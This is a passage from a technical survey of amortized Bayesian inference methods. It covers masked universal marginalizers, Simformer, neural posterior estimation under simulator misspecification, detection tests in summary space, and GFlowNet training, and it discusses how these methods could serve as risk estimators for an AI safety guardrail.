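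Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) tested a much larger departure from the training prior in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences and no real text. Each sequence was generated by a new random system of 8 to 32 interacting variables. They gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages and measured how well it predicted each next byte. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

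The same network compressed source code, speech and DNA better than three standard methods, although the margin on DNA was small (1.94 bits per byte against 1.99). It did no better than chance on the binary digits of π, even after a million digits. A short program can generate those digits, but the network couldn't infer the rule from the digits alone.

The network's success on natural language shows that a synthetic prior can prepare a network for data of a very different origin. However, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the prior's settings by how well the network transferred to natural language, so real text influenced the design. Noise in the generator also gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so the posterior is defined for any Wikipedia article. But they don't compare the network with an exact posterior, so it's unclear whether the network follows its prior's posterior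 or some broader rule that happens to suit text.

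## Networks that answer any combination of evidence and target

A prior-fitted network always answers the same kind of query, predicting the label of a new row from some labelled rows. Other amortized networks let the user choose which variables are evidence and which are targets. For example, a doctor may want to infer a disease from a patient's symptoms or predict symptoms from a known disease, with many test results missing in either case. One network can answer all these queries if its input marks each variable as observed, asked about or ignored.

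With d variables there are 3^d such patterns. Two variables give 9 patterns, and 20 variables give about 3.5 billion. Each pattern also covers many queries, because the observed variables can take different values. Training includes only a fraction of the patterns, so a user can easily ask for a combination that never appeared in training, even if every variable appeared many times in every role.

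### Masked training

Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, trained a network of this kind at the company Babylon Health. They started from a Bayesian network, a model that links yes-or-no variables such as diseases and symptoms by cause and effect. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a complete imaginary patient from the model, with a value for every variable.
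2. Pick a masking probability at random between 0 and 1, and hide each variable with that probability.
3. Feed the network the values still visible, with a marker in place of each hidden one.
4. Read off the network's probability for every variable.
5. Score these probabilities against the complete patient by log loss, and adjust the weights.

As in the coin problem, the loss pushes each output toward the posterior given the visible values. A user can ignore a hidden variable by not reading its output.

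The second step determines how much training weight each pattern gets. With 20 variables, every number of observed variables from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the single pattern with nothing observed has a weight of 1/21. The 184,756 patterns with exactly ten observed variables also share a weight of 1/21, so each gets about one in 3.9 million. Each of these patterns appears on average two or three times in ten million training samples, although its ten observed values can combine in 1,024 ways.

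The best network's probabilities were off by about half a percentage point on average, but its largest error for each set of evidence averaged about 30 percentage points. In a model with 1,000 variables, one error of that size adds only 0.03 percentage points to the average error.

Walecki, Buchard and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models*, applied the method to a medical model with about 1,200 variables. They trained on 300 billion samples, which took about six days on one graphics card. These samples could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of evidence, since there are about 1.6 × 10²⁴ ways to choose just ten of the 1,200 variables to observe. They tested the trained network on 200 sets of evidence that experts had compiled from real data.

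Walecki and colleagues write that the trained network can handle any set of evidence, even one not seen in training. Both Babylon papers cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem implies that an accurate network exists, but not that training will find it. Both teams used the network's output as a starting point for a slower sampling method that corrects it. *Universal Marginaliser for Deep Amortised Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Walecki, Gourgoulias and colleagues, 2019) later extended masked training to models written as computer programs.

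### Simformer and its successors

Scientific simulators often have continuous unknowns, and a user may want the joint distribution of several at once. *All-in-one simulation-based inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Simformer, a transformer built to answer such queries. It receives each parameter and each data value as a separate item, labelled with its identity, its value and whether the user has observed it. Training adds noise only to the unobserved values, and the network learns to remove it. *GenSBI* (2026), a software library with its own version of the Simformer, explains that the loss counts only the unobserved values. To answer a query, the user fixes the observed values and starts the others as pure noise, which the network removes in small steps.

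Three-fifths of the Simformer's training masks select the posterior (parameters given data), the likelihood (data given parameters) or the joint distribution of parameters and data, and the rest are random. When its connections matched the simulator's structure, the Simformer needed on average about a tenth as many simulations as neural posterior estimation on benchmark tasks. Training it on the posterior alone didn't make its posteriors any better, so learning to answer the other queries didn't reduce their accuracy.

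*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) describes the Amortized Conditioning Engine, which outputs a mixture of bell curves for each target in a single pass. This is faster than removing noise step by step. Training splits the variables of each simulated problem at random into evidence and targets. The Engine drew 1,000 posterior samples for each of 100 datasets in 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 130 minutes for the Simformer. The two were about equally accurate. On a radio-signal simulator, the average log probability of the true parameters was 3.14 for the Engine, 3.16 for the Simformer and 1.99 for neural posterior estimation (higher is better).

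The Engine also accepts a new prior for each query, because its training varies the prior. *PriorGuide* (2025) points out that the Simformer's answers are tied to the prior that generated its training data.

*OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) makes "ignored" an explicit role in the input, alongside evidence and target. Five standard kinds of query, such as the posterior and the likelihood, get 80% of the training weight. In the other 20%, each variable gets a random role. Nautival and colleagues show that at the optimum, the network gives the right distribution for every pattern of roles with a positive training probability. But if the three roles are equally likely, a particular mixed pattern of 20 variables has a weight of only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so training barely constrains the network's answer for it.

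On nine of ten benchmark tasks, which had up to 110 variables, the system's posteriors were at least as accurate as those of neural posterior estimation. Its stated uncertainty was close to correct on eight tasks, but it was clearly overconfident on a task whose data included many irrelevant values. These tests mostly cover the standard queries, which also had the most weight in training.

### Patterns that training left out

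Gloeckler and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar patterns. They picked 100 random queries for each of four tasks and compared the Simformer's samples with reference samples from MCMC. They report that the Simformer modelled all the queries accurately.

One of these tasks had 20 variables. Under the Simformer's masking rule, each particular pattern with ten of them observed has a probability of about one in 15 million. If training drew ten million masks, about half of these patterns would never appear. So the network probably answered some queries correctly without having seen their exact pattern. But the test patterns were chosen at random in the same kind of way as the training patterns, and for each one, training included patterns that differed in only one or two variables.

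However, a Simformer can fail when the new pattern is of a kind absent from training. In a toy problem with three variables, Gloeckler and colleagues trained a Simformer that always received all three. It learned their joint distribution accurately, which determines the distribution of each variable alone. Yet it gave the wrong distribution for one variable when they left the other two out of the input. A version also trained on variables in isolation gave the correct distribution. The first network could still have answered correctly if the user had generated all three variables and discarded two, which is slower but uses only patterns from training.

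*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) reports a similar failure that bears on the uniqueness argument. Its standard training adds noise to all the variables, so the network is never trained on inputs that mix clean and noisy variables, which are the inputs that queries with evidence require. The predictor that minimizes the loss is accurate on these inputs too, and experiments with few variables confirmed this. With many variables, however, the trained network failed to generalize to them. Adding training examples with noise on only some of the variables fixed this. These examples did not change the minimizer, so the original objective already determined the right answers, but the network had not learned them.

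Some designs leave whole kinds of query out of training. The Amortized Conditioning Engine always trains with at least one piece of evidence. A query with no evidence, such as the prior probability of a parameter, therefore lies outside its training, as Nautival and colleagues note. A query can also have a familiar pattern of evidence and target but include an unfamiliar variable. *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification* (2026) observes that when a Simformer receives a longer recording than any in training, the later measurements have time stamps it has never encountered.

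### Answers that contradict each other

The rules of probability tie queries together. For any statements a and b,

P(a and b) = P(a) · P(b given a) = P(b) · P(a given b)

The exact posterior's answers are always consistent with one another, because they all come from one joint distribution. An amortized network computes each answer separately, and ordinary log loss has no term that compares one answer with another.

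In the earlier example of the power grid's control software, let a be "the update sets the protective switches wrongly" and b be "a months-long blackout follows". Suppose training covers the first two queries below but not the third.

| Query | In training? | Exact posterior | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| b given a | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| a and b | No | 10% | 0.5% |

The two trained answers determine the third, since 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1, or 10%. But the network has the lowest possible training loss whatever its answer to the third query. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would approve the update if it used the network's direct answer to that query, but block it if it multiplied the first two answers.

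If the network were coherent, meaning that all its answers obeyed the rules of probability, it would have much less freedom. About a million numbers specify the joint distribution of 20 yes-or-no variables, and they determine the answers to all 3.5 billion query patterns. For a coherent network, the uniqueness argument would extend to every untrained query whose answer follows from the answers to trained ones. Some training methods penalize contradictions for this reason, but the masked objectives described above do not.

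Small errors on trained queries can become large errors on other queries, even in a coherent network. Suppose P(b) is 1% and P(a and b) is 0.5%, so P(a | b) is 50%. If the network was trained to estimate the first two and each estimate is off by up to 0.2 percentage points, their quotient can be anywhere from 25% to about 88%. The problem is worst for rare evidence, which also has the fewest direct examples in training.

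Joint queries can also lead to contradictions. The Universal Marginalizer and the Amortized Conditioning Engine both output a separate probability for each target. Douglas and colleagues give the example of two variables that always occur together and each have a posterior probability of 0.1%. Multiplying the separate answers gives a joint probability of one in a million, when the right answer is one in a thousand.

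Both systems can avoid this by predicting one variable, adding a sampled value to the evidence and then predicting the next. This works if the network is accurate on the new evidence. But starting with a different variable may produce a different joint distribution, because each order uses different queries.

Always using the same order would prevent the conflict, since the network would then define a single joint distribution, but it would make some queries slow. To find the probability of an early cause given a late effect, a user would have to sum over all the variables in between, which amortization was meant to avoid.

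### Whether structure carries answers to new combinations

A network might answer unfamiliar queries correctly if it learned how the parts of a problem are related, such as how separate failures lead to a blackout.

Designers can build some of this structure into the Simformer. If a simulator's parameters don't affect one another, designers can block the network's connections between those parameters, so that no query produces a false dependence between them. This improved accuracy most on tasks where few variables were directly related.

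However, the right connections depend on the evidence. Suppose a software fault and a storm are independent, each has a probability of 1%, and an outage happens whenever either occurs. Once an outage has happened, the probability of a fault is about 50%. If the user then learns of a storm, that probability drops back to 1%. A network that kept the two causes separate could not represent this dependence. Gloeckler and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that works out which connections to add for each query, but the algorithm needs a correct diagram of the causes.

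Networks that learn the structure from examples don't reliably apply it to new combinations. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested image generators on simple shapes with three attributes. The training images showed a basic version and versions with one attribute changed, and the test asked for two or three changes together. MaskGIT, a generator that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, averaged 39.5% accuracy on the new combinations. Filling in the parts in random order lowered accuracy to 28.8% but had no effect on the combinations from training. The study argues that continuous training objectives lead to better results, so the figure doesn't apply to all generators. Accuracy here measures whether images show the requested attributes, not whether probabilities are right.

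A network can also apply learned structure to data where that structure no longer holds. For example, Feder and Urbanke's transformers kept applying an independence assumption to the shuffled sequences.

LawZero's Predictor would depend on language for its structure. Sentences can combine familiar words into unfamiliar claims, so a network that can interpret "the switches are set wrongly" and "a blackout follows" may also be able to interpret the two joined by "and". But interpreting a conjunction isn't enough to estimate its probability. If each statement has a probability of 10%, the conjunction can have any probability from 0% (if they exclude each other) to 10% (if they always occur together). The estimate also depends on how the two statements are related, and training may not have covered that relationship for an untried action.

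Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies between the Predictor's beliefs, and they separately assume that language has the needed properties. They don't report a trained Predictor, so it is unknown how often its answers would contradict each other.

### What a consistency check can find

Some contradictions take little computation to check for. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, "a and b" can't be more probable than a, and two phrasings of the same claim must get the same probability. In the grid example, the direct answer was 0.5% and the product was 10%, so at least one of them is wrong by 4.75 percentage points or more. We can't tell which from this check, but a cautious guardrail could use the higher figure and block the update.

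Radev, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *JANA*, use Bayes' rule to check networks that they train together. One network estimates the posterior and another the likelihood. For any hypothesis,

probability of the data = prior × likelihood / posterior

The left side doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the right side must give the same number for every hypothesis. After three heads in the original coin problem, the right side is 0.0512/0.313 for the biased coin and 0.1125/0.687 for the fair coin, both about 0.164. If the posterior network had output 50% for each coin, the results would have been 0.102 and 0.225, and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

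The check is conclusive here because the prior and the likelihood are exact. If a network also estimates the likelihood, its errors can cancel those of the posterior network. Suppose the likelihood network gives the biased coin a 28.1% chance of three heads instead of 51.2%, and the posterior network gives that coin a probability of 20% instead of 31.3%. Both hypotheses give about 0.141, so the check passes even though both networks are wrong.

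Radev and colleagues also compare the networks with the simulator. They first test whether the posterior network's uncertainty estimates are correct on simulated data, then repeat the test on data from the likelihood network. If only the second test fails, the error is in the likelihood network. They caution that training guarantees this kind of consistency only in the "small world" of the simulator, and that inferences about real data may still be wrong.

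Coherent answers can be wrong because even a joint distribution that describes the world badly obeys the rules of probability. For the bag with a few two-headed coins, a network could compute exact posteriors as if the bag held only fair and biased coins. Its answers would all agree with one another, so checking them for consistency would not reveal its overconfidence after twenty heads.

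## Neural posterior estimators given data their simulator does not produce

A network trained on simulations can give coherent but wrong answers when applied to real measurements. For example, an epidemic simulator might turn an infection rate and a recovery rate into daily case counts. If laboratories report some weekend cases on Monday and the simulator has no such delay, the real counts will have a weekly pattern that was absent from the training data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) tests a version of this gap in which weekend counts are 5% too low and the missing cases appear on Monday.

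The prior alone can also cause a gap. In another test from the same paper, the simulator of stellar spectra is unchanged, but the observed stars belong to a metal-poor stream. The training prior described the whole Galaxy, so the training data included few such stars.

### The summary network and the inference network

Neural posterior estimation usually combines two networks. The summary network compresses a dataset x into a fixed number of values z, and the inference network turns z into a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ (for the epidemic, the two rates). Training follows the same loop as in the coin problem, with the loss −ln q(θ|z), where q(θ|z) is the density the inference network gives to the true parameters. This loss adjusts both networks together, so the summary network learns to keep information that helps estimate the parameters and may discard the rest.

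Training averages the loss over simulated datasets because nobody knows the distribution of real datasets or their exact posteriors. So π is the distribution of the simulator's output, and λ is the distribution of real data. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* that using simulated datasets in place of real ones tacitly assumes that π and λ are the same.

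By the uniqueness argument, if the prior and simulator have no hard limits, a network that fully minimized the loss would return the assumed model's exact posterior for any dataset, even one from a different process. Real training never fully minimizes the loss, and large errors can remain on improbable datasets.

### Model error and network error

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, give an example where the exact posterior is easy to compute. The simulator draws 100 values from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, then reports their average and sample standard deviation. The sample standard deviation is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2 in simulated data, but the researchers raised it to about 2.24 by adding noise to the data.

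The assumed model fixes the true standard deviation at 1, so the sample standard deviation carries no information about the mean. The exact posterior, which a converged MCMC run would recover, is still a bell curve centred almost exactly on the sample average, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

This posterior is too narrow. With the added noise, the average is typically off from the true mean by 0.22 instead of 0.1, so the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 62% of the time. The error comes from the model, so MCMC run on the same model produces it too.

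The networks introduced additional error. Cannon and colleagues trained separate networks to estimate the posterior, the likelihood, and the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data. All three were accurate on simulated data but highly inaccurate on the noisy data. The first two gave posteriors that didn't overlap at all. Accuracy fell in every repetition with a new random seed, but the direction of the error was unpredictable, so the researchers couldn't correct for it in advance.

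They then compared the three methods with exact or MCMC posteriors on three models, using 50 observations at each of five levels of mismatch. As the mismatch grew, the networks generally became more overconfident and differed more from one another. Changing the networks' size or design made no qualitative difference. On a model of financial markets, where the mismatch imitated a sudden spike in volatility, no method was satisfactory at every level. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the posteriors from ordinary neural posterior estimation on mismatched data as "misleading and erratic".

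### A test in summary space

Schmitt and colleagues changed the training to make unfamiliar data easier to detect. They added a second term to the loss:

loss = average of −ln q(θ|z) + γ · MMD²(simulated summaries, standard bell curve)

The second term, weighted by γ, pushes the summaries of simulated datasets toward a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. In theory this does not reduce accuracy, because the summary network can rearrange its outputs without losing information.

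The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two sets of points are. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. MMD² is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. Suppose the simulated summaries are 0 and 1, and two points at distance d have similarity e^(−d²/2). If the real summaries are also 0 and 1, MMD² is zero. If they are 4 and 5, the average similarity is 0.80 within each set but only 0.003 between them, so MMD² is about 1.60.

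The researchers set the alarm threshold by simulating many groups of datasets, each as large as the group of real ones, and calculating the MMD for each group. They choose the value that only 5% of these MMDs exceed, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. The miss rate depends on how the real data differ from the simulations, which is usually unknown.

### How error and distance grew

In the first experiment, the networks estimated two means from 100 points with a known spread. The network with two summary values per dataset, the minimum for this task, detected changes in the prior but missed a change in the spread and the addition of unusual noise. The network with four summary values detected all three. However, its posteriors became much less accurate under the changed spread and noise, while the smaller network's posteriors worsened only slightly. The extra values probably carried information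 about the spread, which allowed the test to detect the change but also gave the inference network inputs unlike any in training.

Kühmichel and colleagues recommend two to four times as many summary values as parameters. This should make gaps easier to detect, but the first experiment suggests that it can also make the posterior more fragile. A designer could perhaps avoid the conflict by using a rich summary for the test and a minimal one for inference.

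The second experiment used a tumour simulator that ignored necrosis, the death of cells in the tumour's core. The MMD grew with the share of cells affected, and at 75% the test detected practically every case.

In the third experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used the network and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to choose its moves, to infer from people's reaction times how they make decisions. They replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both. They measured the network's error as the MMD between its samples and the Monte Carlo samples for the same assumed model.

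| Contamination | Median posterior error | MMD in summary space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two methods matched almost perfectly without contamination, but with fast guesses the network's error was more than ten times as large. Both methods used the same wrong model, so the difference comes from the network.

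Groups with a larger summary-space distance also had larger errors, which supports using the distance as a warning. But each distance describes a group of 100 datasets, and errors varied within each group. They ranged from 0.23 to 1.01 for datasets contaminated with slow responses and from 0.13 to 0.56 for clean datasets, so some contaminated datasets had smaller errors than some clean ones.

### False alarms and misses

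In the fourth experiment, Schmitt and colleagues measured miss rates for small groups of data. They trained the networks on a simulator of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, then tested data from three versions of the simulator, each with one part removed, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Part removed | Missed with 1 time series | Missed with 2 | Missed with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0.2% | 4.2% | about 0% |
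| Observation of cases | 21.1% | 19.6% | about 0% |
| Carrier stage | 36.9% | 31.0% | about 0% |

More data should make a gap easier to detect, so the rise from 0.2% to 4.2% in the first row suggests that the individual figures are noisy. The researchers call the detection reliable, which is fair for groups of five. But a guardrail usually has to check a single query, and with a single time series the test missed more than a third of the cases without a carrier stage.

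Germany's real case counts also form a single time series. They passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the simulator describes the period well. But data from a process without a carrier stage would also pass 37% of the time, compared with 95% for data from the full simulator, so a pass multiplies the odds of the full simulator over this alternative by only about 2.6. The German data were well inside the normal range, which is somewhat stronger evidence than a pass alone.

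*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar test to decide when to correct the summaries of a real dataset. The paper attributes a sudden change in its results to the test missing smaller amounts of contamination, which then went uncorrected. A moderate gap between the simulator and the data may therefore be more dangerous than a large one, if it distorts the answer but the test doesn't detect it.

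appliedAI's *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review of the field, notes that researchers have no established set of benchmark tasks for these methods. Error rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Distances, densities and disagreement

The standard diagnostics in the BayesFlow 2 software (Kühmichel et al.) use simulated data to check whether the network's intervals contain the true parameters as often as they should and whether its estimates are close to those parameters. In an example with predator and prey populations, the calibration errors were only 0.008 to 0.021. These checks can reveal poor training, but a network can pass them and still fail on real data that the simulator never produces.

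For real data, BayesFlow offers the MMD test and other outlier scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a summary from the centre of the simulated ones, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. It works for single datasets, but extra summary values can weaken it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, if a real dataset is shifted by three standard deviations along one summary value, a test of that value alone would detect the shift 85% of the time. A test of the total distance over 40 independent values would detect it only about 25% of the time, because random variation in the other 39 obscures the shift.

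*Simulation-Based Inference* recommends some checks that need no inference network. The quickest is to plot the simulated data and see whether the real observation falls within their range, though this can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A more thorough check is to train another network to estimate the density of simulated data, then flag the real observation if its density is exceptionally low.

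A density score has two weaknesses. Cannon and colleagues note that many of the networks used to estimate density themselves generalize poorly to unfamiliar data, and an observation can have a high density without being typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. No low-density threshold would flag that sequence, although it occurs only about once in five billion attempts and a typical sequence has about 80 heads.

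Disagreement between networks is another possible warning sign, since Cannon and colleagues found that separately trained networks diverged more as the mismatch between simulator and data grew. They didn't measure how often disagreement would raise a false alarm or miss an error. They also tried averaging an ensemble's posteriors as a remedy, but the average was sometimes no more conservative than a typical single network. Comparing different methods may reveal errors that networks of one kind share, since the posterior and likelihood networks gave completely separate answers on the noisy data.

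A designer could also train a second network to predict the first network's error. The obvious training target is the log loss, which can be computed directly from simulations, but it combines error with ordinary uncertainty. If a guardrail reports a 0.1% risk for an action whose true posterior risk is 30%, its expected loss is 2.07 nats. Of this, 0.61 nats would remain even with the exact answer, and the other 1.46 come from the error. A network trained to predict the total would tend to flag inherently uncertain questions as well as badly answered ones.

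Separating the two requires reference posteriors for the training examples. At 42 minutes per chain, as in the diffusion task, a thousand would take 700 hours. The second network has the same coverage problem as the first. Adding examples from deliberately corrupted simulators would widen its training range, but only to the kinds of corruption the designer thought of.

Some methods show which part of the data is suspect. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* describes a method by Ward and colleagues that gives each summary value a probability of being incompatible with the simulator. In the epidemic example, these probabilities could direct a researcher to the timing of reported cases. According to appliedAI's review, the method needs a suitable model of the mismatch and extra computation for each dataset, and it works best when the data have few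 dimensions.

### When strange data have ordinary summaries

All the tests in summary space can miss data that the simulator never produces. The added loss pushes the summaries of simulated data toward a bell curve, but it doesn't push the summaries of other data away from it. If the summary of such a dataset happens to fall in the normal range, the test doesn't flag the dataset. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) makes the same point about summaries in cosmology, where an observation can lie outside the range of the simulations while its summary lies inside.

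Schmitt and colleagues give an example in which the simulator differs from the real process, but even a perfectly trained summary network produces summaries that don't show the difference. The simulator produces two measurements of an unknown mean, each with a variance of 2. The best single summary is their average, which has a variance of (2 + 2)/4 = 1. In the real process, the first measurement has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 3, so the average again has a variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1. The summaries have the same distribution in both cases, so a test based on them could not distinguish the two processes with any amount of data.

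In this example, the network still returns the exact posterior of the assumed model, and its reported uncertainty is about right. Its only fault is that it wastes information, because an analyst who knew the real variances would give the first measurement three times as much weight. With two summary values, the network could keep both measurements, and a test could then detect the difference.

The same failure can also hide a serious error. Suppose 100 sensor readings share an unknown mean, each has a standard deviation of 1, and nearly all the readings in training lie between −10 and 10. The summary network averages readings correctly within this range but treats anything above 10 as 10. In a real dataset, most readings are near zero and one is 50. The summary is an average near 0.1, which is ordinary. The exact posterior of the assumed model would be centred 0.4 higher, which is four times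 its standard deviation.

If the sensor was faulty, ignoring the reading brings the network's answer closer to the truth than the exact posterior. But if the reading is the first sign of a real failure, the network has ignored the most important number in the dataset, and the alarm does not go off.

### Unusual data and wrong answers

A network can still give the correct posterior for an unusual dataset. For the original bag of coins, a network that counts heads and computes the log-odds as a linear function of that count gives the exact posterior after twenty tails. Twenty tails come up about once in a million attempts, so a density test would flag them even though the network's answer is correct.

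A network can also give a wrong answer for an ordinary dataset. Three heads are common evidence, but a network that was never trained to predict the next toss after them could get that prediction badly wrong. Tests in summary space would miss this error because they check only the evidence, not its combination with the target.

The last main experiment by Schmitt and colleagues shows that inputs with a larger distance (MMD) can have a smaller error. They trained a network to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, then tested it on more extreme styles and on new digits. When the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles had an MMD of 0.165 and an error of 0.896, while the digit 9 had an MMD of 2.470 and an error of 0.693. Both were above the baseline for familiar images (an MMD of 0.026 and an error of 0.124), so a sensitive test could flag both. But a system that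 could recheck only the most distant inputs would recheck the digit 9 and miss the larger errors on extreme styles.

### Abstention and referral

After an alarm, a system can abstain or refer the query to a slower method. Schmitt and colleagues suggest referral, so that the network handles most datasets quickly and only the suspicious ones need the slower method. They cite a study of more than a million psychological datasets for which MCMC would have taken years. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a million ordinary datasets would still produce about 50,000 unnecessary referrals.

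Referring a query to a slower method also requires that the slower method work. Cannon and colleagues tested a simple one that runs 100,000 simulations and keeps the parameters of the 1% that most resemble the data. It was robust on two of the three models but overconfident on the financial one. If the system can evaluate the likelihood, correcting the network's own answer sometimes takes less computation, but neither approach fixes a simulator that leaves out the relevant danger.

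Serious errors may be rare enough that most alarms are false. Suppose the network answers 1,000 of a million queries badly, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 80% of these. It raises 800 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged queries have bad answers. The system releases the other 200 bad answers, which appear to have been checked and found reliable.

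Abstaining does the most harm when the important queries are the unusual ones. Suppose 1% of a guardrail's queries concern untried actions, and the network is wrong on 30% of these and on 1% of the rest. If the guardrail abstains on every untried action, it still answers 99% of queries, and its error rate on the queries it answers falls from 1.29% to 1%. Both figures look good even though the guardrail now gives no estimate for untried actions, where estimates matter most.

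If the system allows actions by default when the guardrail abstains, untried actions get no screening. If it blocks them by default, it avoids the network's errors but also rejects every untried action that is safe.

Blocking a query can also be the riskier choice. Suppose a storm threatens the power grid, and there is a 5% risk of a months-long blackout if the operators do nothing. A planner proposes a new way to reroute power that would reduce the risk to 1%. The detector correctly flags the proposal as unlike anything in the training data. If the guardrail blocks it, the risk stays at 5%. If the guardrail refers the query to a method that takes 42 minutes, the answer may arrive after the storm.

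## Choosing the training queries: generative flow networks and widened simulators

A detector can flag an unfamiliar query but can't answer it. For the network to answer such a query well, its designer has to change the training data to include similar queries.

### A loss that works for any source of examples

The coin problem's training loop has to draw its hypotheses from the prior. If the designer drew biased coins half the time to give the network more examples of them, training with log loss would lead the network to assign a biased coin 80% probability after three heads, instead of 31%. Reweighting the loss corrects this, but the weights can become very large.

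A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a graph or a theory, one piece at a time. It is trained to build each object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. For Bayesian inference, the reward R(h) of a hypothesis h is its prior times its likelihood, so a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior. The network also learns Z, an estimate of the sum of all the rewards.

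If each object has only one building order, the trajectory-balance loss is

(ln Z + ln q(h) − ln R(h))²

where q(h) is the probability that the network builds h. If the loss is zero for every hypothesis, then Z · q(h) = R(h) for all of them. Because the probabilities add up to 1, Z must equal the sum of the rewards, and q(h) must equal the posterior.

After three heads, the rewards are 0.1125 for the fair coin and 0.0512 for the biased one. If Z is 0.1637 and the network assigns 50% to each coin, the loss is 0.10 for the fair coin and 0.22 for the biased coin. With the exact posterior, both losses are zero. Drawing biased coins more often changes the average loss of a wrong answer, but not which answer has zero loss. The designer can therefore draw training hypotheses from any distribution that gives all of them positive probability.

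Many objects can be built in several orders. A theory with two faults, for example, can start with either fault. The general loss compares Z times the probability of one building sequence with R(h) times the share of the reward assigned to that sequence. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced this loss and reports faster and better training than with two earlier losses, which checked only neighbouring steps and so corrected early steps slowly. However, long sequences can make the training signal noisier. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), once the designer fixes how each object's reward is divided among its building orders, the loss has a unique minimum, at which the network samples from the target distribution.

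This uniqueness disappears if training leaves out some of the objects. Suppose three theories have rewards of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03, and training draws only A and B. Every row of this table then has zero loss:

| | Z | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| First network | 0.07 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Second network | 0.70 | 9% | 1% | 90% |

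Training fixes only the ratio between A and B, so if theory C is the one that predicts disaster, the network's estimate of the risk could be almost anything. Drawing C once could reveal the error, because a network that has Z at 0.07 and gives C a probability of 0.01% has a loss of about 70 on C.

### Exploration, replay and tempering

The simplest way to get training objects is to sample them from the network itself. But if the network wrongly gives theory C a probability of one in a million, it will draw C only about once in a million samples, so it will rarely train on C and correct the error.

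Exploration adds random objects. If 10% of the draws are uniform over 1,000 theories, exploration produces C about once in 10,000 draws. Exploration works much less well for large families of theories. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce about a million theories, and the same amount of exploration would produce C only about once in ten million draws.

Tempering flattens the network's distribution by raising each probability to a power below 1 and rescaling. Suppose C has a probability of one in a million and nearly all the probability is on one other theory. With a power of one half, C appears about once in 1,000 draws. If 10,000 other theories also had a probability of one in a million, tempering would raise their probabilities by the same factor as C's, and C would appear about once in 11,000 draws.

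Replay stores objects found earlier, usually those with high rewards, and trains the network on them repeatedly. This prevents the network from forgetting a theory it found by luck. The store can also hold the human scientific theories that Bengio's 2025 proposal would supply.

All of these methods choose hypotheses for a given set of evidence. A network that answers many queries also needs training on many sets of evidence, and with trajectory balance the designer must choose those sets. Trajectory balance also requires a computable reward, which rules out simulators with intractable likelihoods.

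### GFlowNets on text and on unseen graphs

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) used GFlowNet training to fine-tune language models. One of their tasks was infilling, which means filling in the missing text between a given beginning and end. This is hard for a language model because it generates text from left to right, and computing the posterior would require an infeasible sum over every possible middle. But the model can score any complete passage, and that score can serve as the reward for GFlowNet training. Hu and colleagues found that this training could be an effective alternative to both ordinary maximum-likelihood training and reinforcement learning that maximizes reward.

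Testing how such networks handle objects absent from training requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) used all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours. In the easiest task, the reward depended on the number of nodes of each colour. In a harder one it depended on the colours of neighbouring nodes, and in the hardest on groups of four nodes all connected to each other. They created a test set by picking graphs with at least six nodes and removing them from training, along with every graph that could grow from them.

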